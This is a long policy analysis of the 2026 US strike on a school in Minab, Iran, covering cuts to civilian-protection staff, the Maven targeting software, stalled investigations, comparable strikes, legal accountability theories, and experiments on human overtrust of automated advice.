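The Pentagon had cut most of the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete. That month two senior officials proposed making major changes to the program or abolishing it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work had largely stopped. The Army halted funding for a database of civilian harm that was due to start on October 1, 2025, and for instructors who taught "red teams" to challenge a target's identification before a strike.

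CENTCOM's civilian harm team fell from ten people to one. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, records that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, accepted those numbers but said the other nine had moved to different jobs. He argued that reducing harm had become part of the command's culture and involved dozens or even hundreds of people. Before the cuts, CENTCOM's leaders had pressed to keep its full civilian harm staff of 16, according to The Advocate, which draws on ProPublica's reporting.

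The cuts that matter most for Minab are those closest to target selection. A letter released by Senator Luján's office (2026) says the Pentagon removed civilian harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the civilian protection center where Bryant worked went from 40 people to nine. Bryant says this ended the center's work on updating the no-strike lists. Two defense officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon keeps the remaining staff from investigating Minab.

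The cuts removed people who could have questioned the target, just as the Pentagon was preparing a campaign of thousands of strikes. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. But a fully staffed program might still have missed the school. The wrong entry stayed in place from 2019 through the two years or so when the center was growing, and the inspector general found that slow hiring and weak guidance had delayed the 2022 plan before anyone proposed ending it.

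The inspector general asked for a plan to ensure that the department complies with federal law on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy said a review was underway and did not agree that such a plan was needed.

The department has put more effort into software. The protection center built an AI assistant that summarizes information about civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for these assessments by 97 percent. That figure measures speed, and a quick summary of an old record would still have described the school as a military building.

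CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public sources and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. Checking the target against public information would have had a good chance of identifying the Minab school, because the school had a website.

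However, Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school next month, somebody has to enter the correction in MIDB by hand, or the next planner will see the old label. The analyst had the same problem in 2019. The new flags may also be numerous if many entries are as old as those for Syria. CNN's sources say that commanders had warnings in February and bypassed them. A stronger rule would block a flagged target until a named officer had cleared the warning and recorded why. The September account does not mention such a rule.

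### Feasible precautions

The United States has not ratified the treaty that requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, but the Pentagon's inspector general says the law of war requires American personnel to take precautions to protect civilians.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If a careful search had turned up nothing, an officer could have bombed a school without breaking this rule. At Minab, a search would have turned up a good deal of relevant information. Satellite images showed the wall, the school could be found online, an American analyst had recorded the change, and the databases reportedly carried a warning that the information was old.

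Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues on this basis that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that planners using AI platforms choose which datasets the software draws on, and that these platforms can flag old data and prompt a check against newer images. If planners fed the system outdated data, it argues, failing to set it up properly itself breached the duty. On this view, the duty begins when someone configures the software, perhaps months before any attack.

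That argument fits how targeting now works, because the choice of data has already shaped a target list by the time an officer sees it. But it is weaker in this case, because the old entry was in the official database that planners were supposed to use, so choosing it was not an obvious configuration error. The stronger complaint is that nobody set Maven to compare the entry with a recent image, or that somebody did and then ignored the result.

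The best defense is that what counts as "feasible" depends on military circumstances. Planners had a very long list, and surprise matters most in the opening hours of a war. Holding back targets to recheck them could have left Iranian weapons intact and put American crews at risk. That argument would be strong for a missile launcher that might fire within the hour, but it is weak for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade, whether it was labeled a factory or a naval facility. Commanders could have left it off the first day's list and ordered a new satellite image.

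Even if the planners had known about the school and aimed only at the base, the school would still have mattered, because it was fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation and the strike came in the middle of a school-day morning. The Dutch team at Hawija at least moved its attack to midnight. For a fixed site such as the Minab base, striking at a later hour would have been one of the easiest precautions, though it might have reduced the element of surprise.

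It is harder to say whether any individual broke the law. The staff who set the coordinates may have had no reason to doubt them, but an officer who dismissed a warning did. Lawyers outside the government can't yet match those roles to people. On November 17, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still assessing the strike's legality from publicly available evidence.

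### The investigation

The military knew at once that it had carried out strikes in the area. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. The results indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen's sources said. By March 11 a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, an anonymous official told reporters, and a formal investigation followed. The investigators were to interview everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike.

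A general from outside CENTCOM led the formal investigation and delivered the findings in April to CENTCOM, which has held them since. In July Cohen reported that the third stage of the damage assessment had not begun. In that stage analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the intelligence on a strike. Three sources told CNN that commanders almost always order this review after a significant attack.

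A US official defended the decision not to order the review, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that people unconnected to the agencies involved in the strike should investigate. This argument has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own data. The official also attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and needed more study.

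CNN's sources gave a less flattering explanation. They said Pentagon and CENTCOM leaders did not want a repeat of the year before, when the same kind of review contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. Hegseth later fired the agency's director.

Whichever explanation for the secrecy is right, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed, even though commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. The investigating general's independence is also limited, since CENTCOM commissioned the inquiry, reviews the result, and did the targeting that went wrong.

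Officials have publicly conceded very little. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." He later allowed that a mistake or old intelligence was possible, but suggested that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated. Cooper came closest to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By contrast, less than a month after a drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon had taken responsibility and described its operation.

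The school strike was also the subject of CENTCOM's only active civilian casualty investigation in May, after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents with civilian casualties in Iran. The command has said it had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, so Minab may be unusual mainly for the attention it received.

In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. Crow and Warren (2026) and other Democrats wrote on July 5 about the inspector general's findings. On July 13, about two dozen senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a recurrence. Kaine wrote on July 24 to ask who still had to sign off on the report, and set a deadline of August 14. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told the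 Associated Press that he also expected a full report.

The Pentagon had not released the investigation by late September, and it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Democrats wrote their letters as the minority, so they could ask for the report but not compel anyone to hand it over. When the new Democratic majorities take over in January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena it.

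## Who has been held responsible

The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone as responsible for the Minab strike. The official record is fuller for three earlier strikes, on a hospital in Kunduz, a family's car in Kabul and an aid convoy in Gaza. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of them, but they are the best available guide to what would follow a strike on the warehouse, because in each case investigators concluded that the people who fired had mistaken civilians for the enemy. A decision-support system could easily lead people to make the same kind of mistake.

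### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

Early on October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 of the charity's staff. The crew was supporting US and Afghan ground forces and believed it was firing at an insurgent-held building about 400 meters away. The charity's staff began alerting American officials at about 2:19 a.m. The message passed through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander on the ground understood it and stopped the attack at about 2:38. A CENTCOM summary memo calls the steps several Americans took in those 19 minutes inadequate.

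Three generals from outside Afghanistan investigated the 2015 US airstrike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. CENTCOM (2016) blamed human error, fatigue, and process and equipment failures. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, were considered for punishment. Commanders removed one officer from command, reprimanded and retrained others, and had boards review the flight certification of three aircrew members. They did not court-martial anyone, and the Pentagon refused calls for an independent inquiry, as RFE/RL reported. CENTCOM redacted the names, so the public cannot match most penalties to particular mistakes.

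The military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It also began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before takeoff. That reform was sensible, but it depended on keeping the list current, which a former Pentagon official says did not happen in the years before Minab.

### The car in Kabul, 2021

On August 29, 2021, American forces at Kabul airport were expecting another attack by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, which had killed 13 US troops there three days earlier. Intelligence suggested that the group would use a white Toyota Corolla. After one stopped at a suspect compound, a team in Qatar followed it by drone for eight hours. Analysts saw men loading the trunk and believed the cargo was explosives. A missile hit the car at 4:53 p.m., killing 10 civilians, seven of them children. The driver,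 Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who ran CENTCOM, told reporters in September 2021 that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome" (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the Kabul strike. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that he found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, only an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. His full report is classified.

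Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked two generals what should follow, including McKenzie, who had taken full responsibility. Their recommendations concerned procedure and did not mention punishment. Austin accepted them, and his spokesman said in December that he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable. In the Pentagon's defense, Said, who came from outside McKenzie's command, had already cleared everyone of negligence.

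The Pentagon promised the family a condolence payment but had not paid it by May 2023, when some survivors were struggling in California, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). Drop Site News also reported that the family had not been paid and was on food stamps, and noted that a condolence payment expresses sympathy without admitting fault. The government did help Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues resettle, as their ACLU lawyers acknowledged.

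### The aid convoy in Gaza, 2024

On the night of April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven people. Australia, which lost a citizen, sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's response. He saw the unedited drone video and interviewed officers. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his account as *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024).

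Earlier that night, a local guard on one of the aid trucks had fired into the air. Brigade officers concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy, because nobody had passed them the detailed movement plan that the charity had agreed with the Israeli military. They asked to strike the escort vehicles outside a warehouse, and higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then prohibited strikes around humanitarian convoys for the rest of the night. When the vehicles drove away, the brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and they could attack, although strikes in that zone needed the division commander's approval.

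The first strike probably killed one person. Survivors moved to the second vehicle and then to the third, and the drones hit each in turn, killing the other six people. Israeli investigators found that the second and third strikes broke the rules because nobody had made a new identification of those vehicles.

Within four days the Israeli military's chief of staff dismissed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers. The decision on criminal charges did not come until August 19, 2026. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The chief military prosecutor made the decision because the military advocate general had stood aside over a past professional connection with someone involved.

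The prosecutor was right that the armed guards were real, that the charity had not cleared them with the military, and that the military had tried to reach the charity's staff. These facts explain the first strike better than the other two. The public statement omits the division commander's order and the finding that the later strikes broke the rules. It does mention that the vehicles left their agreed route, but Binskin had concluded that this played no part, because military staff had decided to strike before the vehicles turned south. The charity said the account "muddies the story and shifts the blame", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

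The accounts differ even on the dismissed major's job. Binskin calls him the brigade's fire support commander, who guided the strikes, while the 2026 statement calls him its humanitarian assistance officer. Translation might explain the difference, but a humanitarian assistance officer would presumably help aid workers avoid fire rather than direct it.

In DFAT's *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy* (2026), Australia, Canada and Britain called the decision "shameful". Prosecutors in Poland, which also lost a citizen in the strikes, have run their own investigation, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

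### Eight cases compared

| Decision | Who signed | Who was publicly blamed | Sanction | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Ground commander and aircrew, unnamed | 16 unnamed personnel, including a general | Removal from command, reprimands, retraining | Condolence payments and money to rebuild |
| Kabul car, 2021 | Leaders at the airport and the strike team | McKenzie, by his own statement | None | Apology and help to resettle; payment still due in May 2023 |
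| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Brigade staff, without the division commander's approval | Five officers, identified by post | Two dismissals, three reprimands | Military apology; no compensation known |
| Hawija, 2015 | Dutch and American commanders | Both militaries and the Dutch intelligence services | None known | Apology; lawsuit pending in July 2026 |
| Barisha, 2019 | Ground commander | Nobody | None known | Claim rejected |
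| Minab, 2026 | Unnamed | Nobody, officially | None known | Nothing known |
| Hosting a partner's system, New Zealand, 2012 | A GCSB deputy director | GCSB | None; five recommendations | No victims identified |
| FBI participants filter, 2014–2025 | Unknown | FBI | None known; filter switched off and rebuilt | No notice known |

Rank seems to matter most in the World Central Kitchen case, where a major and a colonel lost their posts while another colonel, a brigadier general and a major general kept theirs. But the dismissed officers were closest to the decision and had gone against the intent of an order, so the lighter penalties higher up may reflect smaller faults. The same comparison can't be made for Kunduz because the names are missing. *Binskin report exposes more flaws at home than in Israel* (Bergin and Shoebridge, 2024) describes a similar tendency in Australia, where no senior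 officer with command responsibility for Afghanistan had been held to account in 12 years.

The type of fault is a better guide to whether anyone was penalized. People were penalized in the Kunduz and Gaza cases, where investigators found violations of the rules of engagement, but not in the Kabul case, where the inspector general found that the team had acted on a mistaken belief without breaking the law. No intelligence producer or software supplier is known to have been penalized in any of the eight cases. Bad or missing intelligence contributed to at least three of the strikes, but most of the cases had no obvious software fault. Some ministers apologized, and those in New Zealand had never heard of the system.

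Eight cases can't establish a rule, and these were included because somebody investigated them and published enough to compare. Only two of the six strikes led to known penalties. Both hit international charities that could keep up the pressure, so publicity might explain the penalties as well as fault does. The Kabul strike counts against that explanation, because it led to no known penalty even though Ahmadi also worked for a foreign aid group and his case was widely reported. Agencies may also discipline analysts in secret. The Muslim News reported a wider count of Israeli investigations, which suggests that penalties of any kind are unusual. Five cases led to disciplinary measures, while 46 had ended with no finding of fault or remained unresolved.

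If the type of fault matters, AI will make penalties rarer. An officer who approves a building as a target because the software ranked it highly has usually followed the procedure, as the team in Kabul did.

### Military discipline and war crimes

Discipline is the quickest way to hold someone responsible and does not require criminal intent, but the institution that made the mistake decides the penalty. American military law also lets prosecutors bring charges of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide without proving that the accused meant any harm. CENTCOM's reasons for not calling Kunduz a war crime do not by themselves explain why nobody faced one of these lesser charges.

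Israeli prosecutors cannot use evidence from the quick inquiry at trial, so military police would have had to collect everything again, more than two years after the strike. Binskin also noted that Israel has no general war crimes statute, so prosecutors rely on ordinary criminal law and military offenses such as disobeying orders.

Liability for war crimes depends on the accused's state of mind. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that international law holds no one criminally liable without a willful act, which can mean an intentional or a reckless one, depending on the violation. Recklessness, roughly, means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. CENTCOM applied a narrower test to Kunduz when it said that the label "war crime" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also generally requires intent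 and knowledge.

Failing to check a target is not by itself a war crime, but Marta Bo of the Asser Institute argues that a gross failure can be evidence of what the officer knew or accepted. She thinks the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to deny that those involved intended the attack or accepted the risk. Her conclusion seems too broad for a planner who trusted the official database. It is more convincing for a commander who bypassed a warning, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the warning concerned this building and that the commander had read it.

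### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be liable for crimes they did not order. A commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, including ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

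A general can be held responsible under the "should have known" standard only if someone under the general's command committed a crime. If the captain honestly believed that the warehouse held only rockets, there is probably no crime for the general to have prevented, even if the general never asked how old the data was.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges close this gap by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate" that its commander must supervise. The idea has some appeal because it puts the duty on the person who can change the threshold or withdraw the system. But software has no intent, so a court would have to decide what counts as its crime, and the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. It would be sounder for the member states to amend the statute.

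The court's reach is also limited. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. Afghanistan is, so the court could in principle have examined Kunduz and Kabul, but in 2021 its prosecutor chose to concentrate on the Taliban and the Islamic State. Israel disputes the court's claim of jurisdiction over Gaza.

### States, civil courts and contractors

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever tools they use, so holding it responsible doesn't require deciding whether the captain, the general or the software made the decisive error. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that AI therefore raises no unique problems for state responsibility, even if it complicates finding a guilty individual.

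A state is legally responsible only if it has broken international law. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, point out that states owe civilians nothing for harm from lawful attacks and often do not pay even for unlawful ones. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, criticizes the same gap. Even an acknowledged breach may not lead to legal compensation. In the Kunduz case, the American commander found that his own personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but the victims received condolence payments, which do not acknowledge any legal debt. Families also generally cannot take a foreign state to the International Court of Justice. Their government must bring the case, and the other state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

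Civil claims in American courts usually fail because the law shields the government from claims over combat. The Foreign Claims Act, the military's main tool for paying local civilians, covers losses unrelated to combat, such as car accidents, according to *Collateral Damages*. If an American truck had hit a family's car in Kabul, that family would have had a clearer claim than Ahmadi's family had.

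Suppliers share this protection. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had marked the plane with a fighter jet's icon, and the crew trusted the icon despite contrary data. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because the plane was shot down in combat. Iran also sued in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability.

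Outside combat, American contractors can use a defense that the Supreme Court recognized in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a supplier from claims over a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of and the government did not. A model that learns its behavior from data may not have precise specifications, so an AI company could find this defense harder to use. But the combat rule would still block a bombed family's claim. The supplier could lose future contracts, but in the Anthropic dispute the Pentagon punished a company for restricting how the military used its product.

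### Crootof's proposal

Crootof argues that an accident can kill hundreds of people and leave nobody legally obliged to pay, explain or change anything. If nobody acted willfully, nobody is a war criminal, which she thinks is right because criminal punishment should require a guilty mind. If the attack was lawful, the state is not responsible either. Domestic courts offer no remedy, and contractors do not bear the cost of defects.

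Rebecca Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposed holding states liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons, which might sink a cruise ship without anyone having intended or recklessly risked it. Her later article, also called *War Torts*, extended the proposal to armed conflict generally, so that states would have to pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. A tort is a civil wrong that entitles the injured person to a remedy, and in ordinary law the same car crash can lead to both a damages claim and a criminal trial. War torts would likewise exist alongside war crimes. Victims would not have to prove intent, and a state that had to pay for its mistakes would have a reason to prevent them.

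Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors with autonomous weapons usually come from a chain of human and machine failures, so accountability should cover the whole system. The proposed claim against the state would cover the whole system without requiring a family in Minab to find out whether an analyst, a database or Maven was at fault.

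### Objections and replies

Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that imposing liability almost without fault would probably upset the balance between military needs and civilian protection in the laws of war. An army might come to treat civilian deaths as an expense, and an enemy could put rockets beneath apartments to make each strike more costly. Paying would not excuse an unlawful attack, however, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution would still apply. A claims body could also charge part of the compensation to the side that hid the rockets, if it had a way to collect.

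Haim Abraham, in a reply to Crootof, objects that she adopts tort law without adapting it to war. Ordinary tort law assumes that courts can gather evidence and that both sides will obey the judgment, but these assumptions often fail in wartime. This is a good reason to use a claims commission with fixed payments instead of thousands of lawsuits. The United States already runs a no-fault scheme of this kind under the War Hazards Compensation Act, which has covered war injuries and deaths among contractors' employees abroad since 1942.

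The incentive may also be weaker than Crootof hopes. The *Vincennes* settlement averaged about $250,000 per Iranian victim. At that rate, compensation for the 157 dead whom Airwars named at Minab would total about $39 million, less than the price of 20 Tomahawk missiles at $2 million each. Paying that from the general budget would hardly change the Pentagon's behavior. It might matter more if the command that chose the targets had to pay from its own funds and explain the cost to Congress.

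No-fault payment could even make responsibility laundering easier, because a government could pay the families and close the case before anyone asked who had bypassed the warning. Condolence payments already carry that risk because they can come with no explanation. Crootof wants victims to receive formal recognition as well as money, but recognition alone would not reveal who made which decisions. The claims body would need the power to demand the target folder and the software's logs, and a settlement should not end a disciplinary or criminal inquiry.

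The political obstacle is harder to overcome, because the states that carry out the most airstrikes would have to agree to pay for the harm they cause. As a smaller step, Congress could extend the Foreign Claims Act to combat losses that the military admits were mistakes. The families in Kunduz and Kabul would have qualified, because the military found that those strikes were mistakes.

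## Testing whether a record prevents or hides responsibility

A government could compensate the family above the warehouse without anyone learning who lowered the threshold or ignored the age of the facility record. Finding that out requires records, which armies and spy agencies already produce in large numbers. Some people who study accountability think officials decide more carefully when they have to sign for a decision, and that records let outsiders find mistakes. Others think records mostly protect the people who shaped the decision.

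### How a record can prevent harm

An officer who knows that a stranger may later ask why she approved a building as a target has a reason to check the old facility record first. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) examines how to manage intelligence analysts. It cites experiments in which having to justify a judgment made people estimate probabilities better and take contrary evidence more seriously.

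After a mistake, a record made at the time is usually better than memory. In 1988 some of the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the approaching Iranian airliner was descending, but the ship's data recordings showed that it was climbing. Without the recordings, investigators would have had little to check the crew's story against. People still disagree about the lesson. Crootof describes a crew that trusted a wrong icon, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe one that rejected the combat system's correct identification. The second mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound advice because a machine gave it. Both accounts could be partly right if the screens showed a misleading symbol alongside correct flight data.

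Records also protect subordinates. If a sergeant writes that the deliveries may have stopped, the captain cannot later claim that nobody raised it.

The best real example is the FBI, whose searches for Americans improved after agents had to write down a reason and get approval first. But audits and penalties became stricter in the same years, so the written reasons may explain only part of the improvement.

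### How a record can hide responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns new behavior that nobody could have predicted, blaming either seems unfair. The usual reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. In the warehouse case, that person is whoever fielded the speech model, but the captain signed the folder.

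Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator nearest an automated system, here the captain, to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applies the idea to people who supervise drone swarms and warns that they may keep formal responsibility after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt or object.

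Military strikes fit this pattern only loosely, because often nobody takes the blame. A survey experiment, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, suggests one reason AI could make that more common. It gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a pilot, human in half the versions and AI in the rest, bombs surrendering soldiers. People were quite willing to blame the AI, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

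Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain what they did. For example, the captain cannot say why the warehouse scored highly. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, engineers and commanders do not know about their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to carry it out. A signature alone seems to close the culpability gap because it supplies a name, but it does not close the other three.

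Audits can make such a record look better than it is. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organization's control systems because the work itself is harder to check. The organization then learns to produce whatever is easy to audit, and outsiders feel reassured whether or not the work is good. Tetlock and Mellers report the same worry about intelligence agencies, where checks on analysts' methods can become "Potemkin-village facades" that deflect awkward questions. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls thin human review of AI output "procedural theater".

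Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" when the person who hears a complaint cannot change the decision and the person who wrote the rule never hears the complaint. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat argues with a gate agent who did not set the policy. GCSB's operators were in a similar position to the agent when they carried out a partner's taskings but had no say in them. Rules that the people applying them cannot change have legitimate uses. A no-strike list, for instance, works partly because a captain can't argue with it. Such rules do harm when nobody who could change them learns of the bad results.

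These writers mostly argue from cases that went wrong, and such cases cannot show how often records work as intended. Experiments can at least test whether people make better decisions when they know they must answer for them.

### What experiments show about having to answer

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured how people behave when they don't have to answer to anyone. In *Automation*, her report for NASA, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18.

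The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the students could check against gauges they knew were always accurate. They followed 3.92 of the six on average, and only one student followed none. They guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below the true figure of 94 percent, but their doubts did not make them check. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

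Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability on a similar task in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not. Answering for something else, such as speed, did not have the same effect. A command that checks whether its target list is full by six each morning may therefore not reduce these errors.

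In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using a decision aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared when they were accountable.

Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment may also have had little effect because pilots already feel accountable.

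All of this is weak evidence about wartime targeting. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability with automation, both about monitoring a machine, and noted that nobody knew how long the effect lasts. A student who expects an interview in an hour may behave differently from an officer weeks into a campaign.

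*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many years of experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions. It is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decide than in a particular result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to adopt its view.

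Philip Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." People who have to explain a decision that has already gone badly tend to defend it. One study found this most among managers with little job security who faced a skeptical board, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work. An officer called in to explain the bombing of a school is in much the same position.

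A military staff rarely meets these conditions. A captain usually knows that the general wants a full list. An inspector from outside the command would be much closer to the audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend, but only if the captain expects an inspection.

### What people do with a machine's advice

A signature records the final decision, but much of the machine's influence comes just before it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone task with 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw images marked as enemies or civilians, decided which mark one of them had carried, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could be wrong, but they did not know its opinions were random.

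When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. People who changed their answer rated their confidence at about 48 out of 100 both before and after. A log of final decisions would not have recorded this hesitation. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not design the task to copy real target identification.

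West Point cadets did better in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The 236 cadets and a comparison group of 702 young, university-educated civilians identified aircraft as friendly or enemy in seven to ten seconds, then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians did. They changed them nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

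The researchers suggest that military training teaches better-calibrated trust. Another explanation is that the cadets needed advice less because they were better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The cadets also paid attention to testing, so the information a screen displays about a model's reliability matters. If a command tells its staff that the scores are reliable, many of them will act on that, and the record should show who told them.

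Advice can also change moral judgments. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

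Every group received advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. Still, an investigator who saw only the final answers could not tell how much the last piece of advice had influenced them. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that software can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. A useful record would therefore include the officer's judgment before the software gave its own.

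### Five questions to ask of any record

The theories and experiments suggest five questions for a log, warrant, memo or signature.

1. Was it made before the act? Accountability seems to improve judgment mainly when people know about it beforehand, and explanations written later tend to be defensive.
2. Does it show what the signer saw? Otherwise an investigator cannot separate the signer's mistake from a mistake by whoever chose the evidence.
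3. Could the signer refuse? If refusing was impossible in practice, the signature shows only that someone was present.
4. Does someone outside the command hold it? A command that keeps the only copy can delay, classify or lose it.
5. Has anyone acted on such a record? People have little reason to fear or trust a file that nobody uses.

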